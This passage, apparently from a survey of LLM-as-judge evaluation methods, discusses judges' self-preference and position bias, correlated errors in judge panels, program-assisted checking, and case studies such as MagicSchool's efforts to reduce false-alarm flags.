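Adding human verdicts to the statistical model also left the family effect almost unchanged. The verdicts came from two people who didn't know which models had written the answers, and covered the 248 pairs on which they agreed. Their overall agreement was fairly modest (a kappa of 0.48), so the verdicts could have missed smaller differences in quality.

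Position bias probably hid some of the family preference, because a pair counts as a tie when swapping the answers reverses the winner, and ties add nothing to the measured preference. Swapping reversed the winner in 55 percent of all pairs and in 79 percent of those that Gemma judged. Random mistakes can't explain Gemma's rate, because a judge that follows a real preference with probability p on each presentation reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half. Gemma could reach 79 percent by picking the first answer 88 percent of the time, whatever the answers were. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the average preference was 21 points, but these pairs may be unusual in other ways.

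### When a judge is right to prefer itself

Much self-preference is justified. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on math, factual and coding questions. They focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. A judge that chooses its own answer shows legitimate self-preference if that answer is correct and harmful self-preference if it is not.

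When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer on the math questions, that answer was correct 97 percent of the time. The figure for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 95 percent. On the factual and coding questions, the figures for both models were between 81 and 89 percent. Models that solved more problems also tended to judge more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

However, when Qwen's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time on math questions and 73 percent of the time on factual questions. Stronger models generally showed more of this harmful self-preference on both.

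Both findings can hold because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 90 of 100 such pairs. It chooses its own answer in 88 of those 90 pairs and in 8 of the 10 where it is wrong. Then 88 of its 96 choices in its own favor, or 92 percent, are legitimate, yet it still prefers its own answer in 80 percent of the pairs where that answer is wrong. An evaluator looking for a candidate's rare errors would care more about the 80 percent figure.

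The harmful figure doesn't necessarily measure favoritism either. A judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one will probably do so no matter which model wrote it. Pombal and colleagues adapted this measure partly for that reason, comparing each judge's mistakes on its own outputs with its mistakes on other models' outputs.

### Studies that found little or no effect

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found no significant self-preference in a small check of their judge. Their study tests whether chatbots keep following an instruction, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, as a conversation gets longer. GPT-5.4 was the main judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rescored 200 of the outputs. The largest difference in favor of a judge's own model family was 1.2 percent (p = 0.31). All three judges ranked the candidates in the same order.

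The task probably helped, since the judge only had to decide whether an answer followed one stated rule. But the check covered only 200 outputs from seven candidates, fewer than 30 per candidate, so it could easily have missed a bias of a few points. The paper also contradicts itself, stating that the main judge never evaluates its own model but reporting GPT-5.4's verdicts on GPT-5.4 in the same check.

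A larger experiment removed writing style as a clue to which model was which. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose 20 elements for a story from a list of 200, without writing any text. A simple classifier still identified the right model from its choices 51 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

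All ten models then rated the selections on a 7-point scale without knowing which model had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated its selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

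The average effect was near zero, but it varied substantially from judge to judge. Individual judges may still have been biased, because one that favors itself can cancel out one that underrates itself. The result is also consistent with the medical study, where the judges read full answers. Together, the two studies suggest that much of the bias may depend on how an answer is written.

### Familiar text and author labels

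Awuni and colleagues found that family preference may partly be explained by how probable an answer's wording is under the judge model. On average, the judge assigned about twice as much probability to tokens in answers from its own family as to tokens in other answers. Adding this measure to their statistical model reduced the family effect by 61 percent. This doesn't prove that familiar wording causes the preference, because something else could make an answer both easier to predict and more likely to be preferred.

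Pombal and colleagues' results suggest familiarity isn't the whole explanation. Even among the outputs judges found easiest to predict, the self-preference ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.48. The researchers also asked each judge to guess whether it had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs judges recognized as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. Recognition might cause the leniency, or judges might be more likely to say they wrote an output when they consider it good.

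Chae and colleagues directly tested whether a judge's ratings depend on who it believes wrote a selection. They paired each judge's own selections with another model's selections that the judge had scored similarly. The judge then rated each selection twice, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled as another language model's. Scores averaged 0.43 points higher on the 7-point scale with the first label than with the second. The selection's true author made no significant difference.

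All ten judges gave higher scores under the "your own" label. Compared with their ratings without labels, six judges raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered scores for work labeled as outside work. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for its supposed own work, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for supposed outside work. In a follow-up with 90 research proposals, the "your own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

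In the medical experiment, by contrast, naming the models slightly reduced self-preference. A judge may not connect its model name with itself, whereas the label "your own" is explicit. A team should therefore be careful about asking a model to write a report and then grade it in the same conversation, where the report appears as the model's own work.

### Ways to reduce self-preference

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had judges compare two answers on one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5 percent.

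To measure the bias, they looked for pairs of answers of equal quality. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 models to 100 questions, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. The researchers then measured how often a judge chose its own answer from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons that didn't involve its answers. More capable models weren't reliably less biased.

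This method is cheap (scoring cost $77.81), but the pairs it treats as equal in quality may not be. The two scoring models differed by more than 0.25 points on over half of the answers. On deliberately difficult cases, the method agreed with human reviewers about 80 percent of the time on whether two answers were equally good.

Having the judge compare answers on one quality at a time may reduce self-preference more than giving it a list of qualities. In the medical study, giving the judges five criteria hardly changed the bias, but they scored all five and ranked the answers in a single response. But the evidence for separate judgments is mixed, since judging one criterion at a time slightly increased self-preference in the IFEval tests by Pombal and colleagues.

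Results on whether reasoning reduces self-preference appear to conflict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and that long reasoning reduced this further. Pombal and colleagues found no such improvement on IFEval. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84 to 92 percent, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

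The two measures can move in different directions. Chen, Wei and colleagues measure how often a judge accepts its own mistakes, while the ratio divides that rate by how often it accepts other models' mistakes. If reasoning halves both rates, the judge makes fewer harmful errors but its ratio stays the same. If reasoning cuts the rate for other models by a larger fraction, the ratio rises. Claude's ratio has a wide margin of error, but a judge can become more accurate without becoming fairer.

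The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a model family that isn't among the candidates. This avoids direct self-preference, though models from different developers may still resemble each other if one was trained on the other's outputs. A panel of judges can reduce the effect of one judge's bias, as long as the same family doesn't dominate both the panel and the candidates.

### When self-preference changes a ranking

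Self-preference changes the ranking of two candidates only if the judge's extra leniency toward one is larger than the true gap between them. If neither candidate is related to the judge, self-preference should have little effect. If both run on the judge's model, as when a team compares two prompts for the same model, each probably benefits by a similar amount and most of the bias cancels.

The riskiest comparison is between the judge's own model and a close competitor. The average family preference that Awuni and colleagues found, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot leaderboard. The median gap was 1.1 points. These figures are only roughly comparable because the leaderboard calculates its win rates differently.

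A strong bias can also overturn a large lead. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 had an average rank of 1.9 across all eight judges, far ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra at 3.4. But Terra gave its own answers an average rank of 1.44, so it would have won if it had been the only judge. Two answers can't share first place, so their ranks must add up to at least 3, and no competitor could have averaged better than 1.56. Qwen 3.8 27B also favored its own answers, but it gave them an average rank of only 6.7, so its bias couldn't have made it the winner.

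In factual scoring, a lenient judge can only add points for wrong claims, so a candidate with fewer wrong claims has less to gain. Suppose the judge's own model writes a heat pump report with 80 percent of its cited claims supported, and a competitor's report has 85 percent. If the judge accepts every supported claim but overlooks 38 percent of its own model's errors and 1.9 percent of the competitor's, as GPT-5 did with code, the less accurate report wins with 87.6 percent (80 + 0.38 × 20) against 85.3 percent (85 + 0.019 × 15). If only 75 percent of that report's claims had been supported, it would have scored 84.5 percent and stayed just behind. The differences may be much smaller in claim checking than in code, because the judge can read the source.

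## Comparisons of one judge with several

Evaluators often combine the verdicts of several judges, called a panel, to avoid depending on one judge's biases. If one judge overlooks an unsupported claim in a report on heat pumps, the others can outvote it, but only if most of the panel notices the problem.

### The 2024 case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from different developers. The judges marked answers from three question sets as correct or incorrect, with the correct answer included in the prompt. The panel decided by majority vote. The table shows each judge's agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa.

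| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel's chatbot rankings also correlated more closely with those of Chatbot Arena users, at 0.92 compared with 0.82 for GPT-4. The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo.

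However, the panel beat Haiku alone by at most 0.014, and Haiku did better on HotpotQA. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing GPT-4, not from having three judges. Changing GPT-4's prompt to tell it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725, which closed about 70 percent of its gap to the panel.

The panel's one clear advantage was that its errors varied less from one candidate to another. On multi-step questions, the gap between its accuracy scores and the human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across candidates, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

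### Nine judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much information a larger panel provides. Nine models from seven families labeled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two possible explanations. A hundred people had labeled each item, and their most common label counted as correct.

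Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. The effective number of votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average error correlation across all pairs. The formula comes from survey sampling. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average error of k judges has variance

(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

With n_eff independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n_eff, and setting the two equal gives the formula. The nine judges' errors on MNLI had an average correlation of 0.391, so

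n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes. The first five already provide 1.96.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

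Kohli estimates that nine judges with these error rates would have reached about 94 percent on MNLI if they had erred independently. The actual judges all agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1 percent. With independent errors, that rate would have been about 0.02 percent.

Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. The correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature made little difference, and step-by-step reasoning lowered the effective number of judges to 1.94. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the estimate for independent judges.

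The comparison with the best single judge is somewhat unfair to the panel. Kohli identified the best judge from the same labels used to score it, and the best judge was Qwen3 32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Claude scored 68.3 percent on MNLI, 3.7 points below the panel. The average judge scored 67.5 percent. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a team without labels to show which judge is best, but a team with labels can often do as well with one judge.

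Ambiguous items explain some of the shared errors. Kohli simulated panels of people by drawing ten human labels at random for each item. The draws were independent, but the panels gave only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes because people also depart from the majority label more often on ambiguous items. By the same formula, their error correlation is 0.08 to 0.17, well below the judges' 0.33 to 0.39.

Shared errors could limit how much extra judges improve claim checking, as a simple model shows. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 20 percent of unsupported claims. On 39 percent of these claims, all the judges return the same verdict, and on the rest they err independently, which gives an error correlation of 0.39. A majority of three then accepts 14 percent of unsupported claims, and a majority of nine accepts 9 percent. If all the errors were independent, the figures would be 10 and 2 percent.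 No panel of this kind could get below 7.8 percent, because adding judges cannot correct errors on the 39 percent of claims where they always agree.

### From short labels to long reports

Labeling pairs of sentences is quite different from scoring a twelve-page report, but judges share errors on other tasks too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 compared 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The three averaged 92 percent accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided the equivalent of only 1.4 independent votes.

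Adding three Gemini models and five small open-weight ones raised the effective number of votes to 3.8, but the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 93.3 to 91.5 percent. (The paper's introduction states that the mixed panel had the highest accuracy, which is true only of its other dataset, on safety.) The effective number of votes measures how independent the judges' errors are, not how many errors they make, so adding weak judges just to raise it can lower accuracy.

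Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues tested whether ten judges significantly preferred the better answers in samples of 100 pairs. In one category, the result was significant in 79 percent of samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as separate observations, and in 52 percent when they counted each pair once.

For subjective scoring, a team may want to know how opinions vary as well as which is most common. If 60 percent of people choose one label and 40 percent another, a panel's votes should split in about the same way. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested this with 32 judges on Kohli's three datasets. The panel matched the human split about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. A different panel of 32, judging whether online comments were toxic, matched it only about as well as 1.5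 people would.

Averaging several judges' scores can still help. In the Indian-language study, Mukherjee and colleagues found that using five judges instead of one brought the scores 7.6 to 9.5 degrees closer to the human ones. The average of five judges matched the other raters better than one person did on task quality, but not on linguistic acceptability or hallucinations, because averaging removes the judges' individual quirks but leaves any difference from human opinion that they share.

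In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the examiners disagreed about how to apply the grading rules, 22 of the 26 models scored in or near the range used by two of the examiners, and none consistently scored in the third examiner's range. A panel of these models would have hidden the disagreement among the experts.

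The best evidence for panels on long texts comes from German law exams. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested models on criminal law answers averaging about 6,600 words and on shorter public law answers. Combining open-weight models raised agreement with expert grades (weighted kappa) by up to 0.15 over the best single model in the group. The combinations came closer to the strongest closed model but didn't match it. The study had only 71 answers to one criminal law case and 16 to one public law case, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

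Panels may help more with numerical grades than with labels because harsh and lenient scores partly cancel out. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, cites the 0.15 gain as a reason for using three judges and takes their median score because judges can differ in severity.

Other results are mixed. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), accuracy was 0.67 with one judge, slightly lower with two, and higher as the panel grew to four. Each step added a different model, so the gain may come from better judges rather than more judges. *ReportLogic* (2026) found that one judge trained to assess the logical quality of research reports agreed with experts more often than strong general models or ensembles did.

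### A different kind of judge

If LLM judges share errors because developers build and train them in similar ways, a different kind of model might make different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with two decision models that return only probabilities, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

The researchers took the 12 most confident errors that each decision model made on each of seven sets of texts, or 84 errors per model. Three LLM judges evaluated the same items, giving 252 verdicts per model. For Jev's errors, 96.0 percent of these verdicts repeated the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent. The expected rates account for each LLM judge's general harshness on a criterion.

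Some of these errors may be defensible verdicts. Jev made 72 of its 84 confident errors on texts that several people had rated, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those. The Decider also isn't fully independent of LLM judges. Its developers built it on a Qwen model, and its training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a model related to one of the three judges, to label some of the data. Even so, the results suggest that a different output format is not enough to make a judge err differently.

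This limits the benefit of combining them. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a cascade, which uses the decision model's verdict when its confidence is high and an LLM judge's verdict otherwise. With the cheaper LLM judges, cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with confidence thresholds chosen using the correct labels. On most sets, however, a cascade could match the best LLM judge for less than half the cost. Taking the judges' median verdict never significantly beat using the most accurate judge alone.

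### Models' descriptions of themselves

Judges may also share a bias that comes from how models present themselves. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behavior and collected 2,500 of their answers to ordinary requests. A panel of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated all the answers, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

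One of the five traits was responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request. On this trait, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the panel's ratings but only 0.18 with people's. If a team had checked the questionnaire only against the panel, the questionnaire would have seemed to predict behavior fairly well. Direct self-preference can't explain the result, because no judge rated models from its own developer.

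The finding is only suggestive, as Contreras acknowledges. It appeared on one trait out of five, and the difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = 0.04, with no correction for testing several traits). But noise in the human ratings doesn't seem to explain the finding, since correcting for noise raises the correlation of 0.18 only to 0.26.

Noise in the human ratings does explain much of another difference in the study. The panel's verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, while people's correlated at only 0.44. The human ratings had a reliability of 0.31, so even a perfect relationship would have appeared as a correlation of about √0.31, or 0.56. Dividing 0.44 by 0.56 to correct for this gives 0.79, which is close to the panel's 0.87.

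### Four designs for the heat pump evaluation

The heat pump team could use one judge throughout, a panel throughout, a different judge for each stage, or one judge plus program checks. Checking the 40 cited claims against their full sources takes 320,000 tokens of input, as in the earlier estimate. Four instruction checks and two ratings, each in a separate call, take another 60,000 if the report is 10,000 tokens long. At the Claude Opus 4.6 price, this input costs $1.90 per report.

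| Design | Input cost per report | Error it removes | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge throughout | $1.90 | The judge's offset, when comparing agents | Its biases toward particular agents, in every stage |
| Panel of three throughout | $5.70 | Part of each judge's individual error | Errors that the judges share |
| Different judge for each stage | $0.50 | One judge's quirks affecting several scores | Each judge's errors in its own stage, and any they share |
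| One judge plus program checks | $1.85 | Judge errors on anything a program can verify | Judge errors on everything else |

The panel's cost is calculated with all three judges at the same price. Three judges at GPT-4o-mini's price would cost 17 cents, so a panel of small models can be much cheaper than one strong judge, as it was in 2024. A panel reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. Rotating the judges cancels their average offsets for about the cost of a single judge.

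The 50-cent figure depends on the claim judge costing one eighth as much as Claude Opus 4.6, which is plausible for citation checks. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges on citations in research reports and found that price didn't predict accuracy, even though the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the second cheapest, was competitive with models that cost up to eight times as much.

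Using different judges also requires more tuning. Polished prose can still raise both the factual and subjective scores if the claim judge and the rating judge both reward it.

Program checks can remove even errors that all the judges share. In the heat pump evaluation, replacing one instruction check with a program saves 5 cents. The team could also use a program to confirm that each cited link works and that every figure in a claim appears in its source.

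*Co-Eval* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge the results of relevant programs, such as whether a piece of Python code compiles, and the judge then scores the code on several criteria. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.547 with programmers' ratings, compared with 0.223 when the same model judged each answer separately without help. Judging answers in batches, which Co-Eval also does, raised the correlation to 0.453 without any programs, so the full system added only 0.094 to the gain from batching.

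The effect on bias was larger. When Wu and colleagues made some answers longer and inserted errors into them, the judge ranked the longer version first 98 percent of the time with batches alone and 14 percent of the time with Co-Eval. Compiler results and automated checks for bugs and poor structure made the most difference. Randomly chosen checks lowered the correlation with human ratings to 0.438, slightly below that of batches alone. Co-Eval used about 2.3 times as many input tokens and 1.7 times as many output tokens as batches alone.

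No program can check a heat pump report the way a compiler checks code. A program can confirm that "40 decibels" appears in the source, but the judge still has to decide whether the source gives that figure for the same heat pump model and distance as the report.

The team could also combine designs, using a program to find the table of prices and one judge to check claims and the remaining instructions. A panel of three would rate only clarity and usefulness, where averaging numerical scores may help most. The two extra judges for those ratings would add 20 cents, for a total of $2.05 per report.

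## How published benchmarks and a deployed product use LLM judges

Few teams compare judging designs before choosing one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff write that researchers typically pick the judge's model, prompt and rating scale by intuition. Five evaluations from 2026 show how teams use judges and what they check.

Two of the five test memory. *AMA-Bench* uses factual questions about long records of an AI agent's actions. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether a chatbot takes account of things a user only implied. For example, a user mentions wanting to avoid distractions before an exam and, much later, asks whether to start a new TV series. Many replies would be acceptable, as long as they fit the earlier goal.

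*ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks 304 models on Chinese-language tasks. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* compares ways of building systems that search documents before answering. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, looks for failures in its products.

| Evaluation | Judge | What it scores | Why a judge is useful | What people did |
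|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AMA-Bench* | A model with a yes-or-no prompt | Answers to factual questions | Right answers can have different wording | Wrote and reviewed reference answers |
| Li and colleagues | A model with separate criteria for each task | Factual recall and consistency with implied goals | Many different replies can be right | Checked that the new questions require memory |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Answers that a similarity measure can't settle | Similar wording can hide an error | Graded answers for comparison (kappa 0.81) |
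| *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* | GPT-5.1 | Relevance, and support from the retrieved text | Support depends on meaning | Two annotators checked the support scores |
| Rohlfs and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, later three models | 21 kinds of failure, from false claims to excessive praise | Analysts can't read millions of messages | Reviewed flagged responses |

Checking questions and reference answers makes a test fairer, but it can't show whether the judge marks responses correctly. This matters less for *AMA-Bench*, whose judge has a reference answer, than for questions with no single right answer.

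Li and colleagues use one scoring protocol for both kinds of memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest system they tested, scored 71.8 on factual recall and 26.1 on implied goals. They report the difference as a drop in performance, but the judge may score implied goals more strictly. Every system showed a large drop, which stricter scoring could also produce. Comparing systems on the same task avoids this problem.

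Fang and colleagues use their judge sparingly. A program scores 68 percent of the tasks by exact matching. For another 24 percent, a similarity measure accepts answers that score above 0.92 and rejects those below 0.60, and GPT-4o judges only the answers in between. This keeps the judge's biases out of most scores, but the judge can't correct mistakes in answers it doesn't evaluate. For example, the similarity measure might accept "55 decibels" as a match for "40 decibels" if the rest of the sentence is identical.

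Fang and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o, as a judge, favored OpenAI's models. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.81 overall and 0.79 on outputs from other developers, which they take as a sign of minimal bias. But kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors. If the judge wrongly passed some of OpenAI's answers and wrongly failed as many from other developers, it could agree with humans about equally on both groups and still shift the ranking in OpenAI's favor.

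### When the same model writes and judges every answer

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* uses GPT-5.1 both to write the answers for every configuration in the main experiment and to judge them. Because GPT-5.1 wrote both answers being compared, a general self-preference can't favor either one. In the four-part score, the judge–candidate interaction is the same for both answers and cancels.

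The argument rules out a preference based only on which model wrote the answer, but the judge's leniency could still vary between configurations. When a search returns poor documents, GPT-5.1 may fill the gaps from what it learned in training. As a judge, it may find those additions believable because it learned the same things. A configuration with worse search results would then benefit more from the judge's leniency.

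The study tests whether improvements from separate techniques add up when a system combines them. If the judge were equally lenient toward every configuration, the gaps between them would narrow, but the conclusion wouldn't change much because every improvement would shrink by the same factor. The main result on search quality doesn't depend on the judge, because a formula calculates it from labels that mark the relevant documents. Three techniques should together have improved search by 47 percent but improved it by only 17 percent.

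The argument that the judge's bias cancels out also fails when the answers come from different models, because the judge could favor one model's answers. This problem applies to the study's test of whether a stronger answering model reduces the need for an elaborate search system.

A judge that didn't write the answers provides a better check. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.1 as judge, the absolute scores changed but the four main configurations stayed in the same order. Claude Opus 4.7 also scored 220 examples, and its scores had a correlation of 0.44 and a kappa of 0.35 with GPT-5.1's. This agreement on single answers is modest, so small differences between configurations aren't very reliable.

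### How often researchers check their judges

Yang and colleagues analyzed 3,334 papers on text generation. Of these, 679 used an LLM judge, 433 of those also used human evaluation, and 254 explicitly compared the two. Those 254 are 37 percent of the papers with an LLM judge and 7.6 percent of all the papers. The lower figure is widely repeated, including by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, as the share of studies with an LLM judge that compare it with people, but its denominator includes papers without a judge.

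The same correction raises the 2025 rate from 16 percent of all papers to about 35 percent of those with a judge.

Most papers that used an LLM judge still didn't report checking it, and some could have done so easily. Of the 179 papers that used both a judge and human raters without comparing them, 76 percent had both assess at least one of the same criteria. But some of the remaining papers may have used a judge that earlier research had already tested on the same kind of task. Yang and colleagues accept results from a suitable public benchmark as an alternative to new human ratings.

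These counts are approximate because language models extracted them from the papers. In a sample of 90 papers, human readers agreed with the models 89 percent of the time on whether a paper contained a comparison.

Judges that are compared with human ratings don't always match them well. In 70 papers that people read in detail, judges' correlations with human ratings were moderately high for overall quality, but the median correlation was near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. A judge that does well on overall quality therefore still needs to be checked on each criterion.

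### False alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool began with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its only judge. The model checked each response separately for 21 kinds of failure, including false claims, shallow reasoning and excessive praise. Flagged responses go to an analyst, who may recommend a change to the product. Separate systems handle immediate safety alerts.

Most of the flags appeared to be false. A second LLM judge re-examined 140,000 failures flagged over six months and couldn't confirm 94 percent of them. In one incident, a vendor's update to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97 to 11 percent in a day. The team investigated and confirmed that only the measurement had changed.

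When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms can easily outnumber the failures it catches. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 responses contain a failure. A judge that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other responses produces about 110 flags, of which only about 9 percent are correct.

Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes. They ran most checks several times and flagged a failure only if every run found one. They chose a judge model separately for each check. They also softened the rubrics, for example by telling the judge to pass a response if the failure was debatable.

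The old rubric for excessive praise shows why this was necessary. It flagged any short passage with three phrases of praise, even if the feedback was specific and included corrections. The new rubric requires at least five, and the praise must also clearly crowd out the educational content.

The team tested the changes on responses to 2,482 artificial prompts. The original setup produced 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real (0.6 percent precision). The new setup produced 88, of which 43 were real (49 percent precision). The table shows the share of responses flagged by six of the checks.

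| Check | Before | After | Final judge | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow reasoning | 54.7% | 0.12% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 |
| AI-style writing | 43.7% | 0.04% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 |
| Weak arguments | 15.3% | 0.04% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 |
| Ungrounded claims | 4.2% | 0.00% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 |
| False factual claims | 1.9% | 0.04% | GPT-5.4 | 1 |
| Mathematical errors | 0.3% | 0.40% | GPT-5.4 | 5 |

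The checks for shallow reasoning and AI-style writing produced 61 percent of the original flags. The same judge raised far fewer false alarms about facts and mathematics, probably because a strict reader can call almost any short answer shallow.

The two kinds of scoring also needed different rubrics. For six checks, all about style or the quality of the writing and reasoning, the team told the judge to ignore a problem unless it dominated the response. That rule would work poorly for factual accuracy, since one false claim can matter even if everything else is right.

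The two precision figures aren't fully comparable, because people reviewed all 88 new flags, while fixed rules dismissed some of the 4,002 old ones, possibly including real failures. But this can't explain the improvement, since even if the old setup had found all 43 real failures, its precision would have been only 1.1 percent.

The 49 percent figure also depends heavily on two simple checks. Thirty of the 43 real failures were responses that were malformed or ended abruptly. The other 19 checks produced 58 flags, of which 13 were real, or 22 percent. (A note in the paper counts 20 flags for incomplete answers as real, but its main text calls them false. The main text must be right, because those 20 and the 30 malformed or cut-off responses would already exceed 43.)

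MagicSchool ended up using Sonnet for 12 checks, GPT-5.4 for eight and Claude Haiku 4.5 for one. This is weak evidence against using a single judge, because the team didn't test each change separately. Its records suggest that the rubrics made the biggest difference. Extra runs helped less, with flags on three critical checks falling by about 40 percent when the team went from one run to three. The company might have achieved much of the improvement with one model and better rubrics.

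Five other checks, most of them for following instructions, never became precise enough to use. Their best versions still flagged 2 to 21 percent of responses. Each had to find every instruction in a long conversation and decide whether the response followed it. The team now plans to write separate checks for the most important instructions.

### Why synthetic failures can't show how many real ones a judge misses

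Softening the rubrics and requiring all runs to agree on a failure make it easier for real failures to pass. To guard against this, Rohlfs and colleagues created 570 examples of severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each check. In one, a student discloses thoughts of self-harm in an essay and the AI comments only on the writing. The new setup caught all 570 examples.

The share of real failures that a judge catches is

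failures caught / all failures that occurred

The synthetic examples don't show how many failures occur in real use or how obvious those failures are. The team deliberately left out borderline cases. It also dropped examples on which LLM judges and human reviewers disagreed, which could remove the failures that judges tend to miss.

Requiring all runs to agree before flagging a failure lowers the detection rate for borderline failures more than for obvious ones. Suppose that 10 of 50 real failures are obvious, and the judge catches them in every run. It catches each of the other 40 in 80 percent of runs, and its errors are independent across runs. If five runs must agree, the chance of flagging a borderline failure is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. The judge would then catch all 10 obvious failures and about 13 of the others, or 46 percent of the 50. It would still score 100 percent on a test containing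 only obvious failures.

The small number of examples adds uncertainty. If a judge catches 12 out of 12 failures, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true catch rate on similar failures extends down to 73.5 percent. For 79 out of 79, it extends down to 95.4 percent.

Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the examples as a check that severe failures still trigger a flag. They used synthetic cases because earlier random samples of real conversations contained too few failures to be useful.

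### Continuing checks and Google's advice

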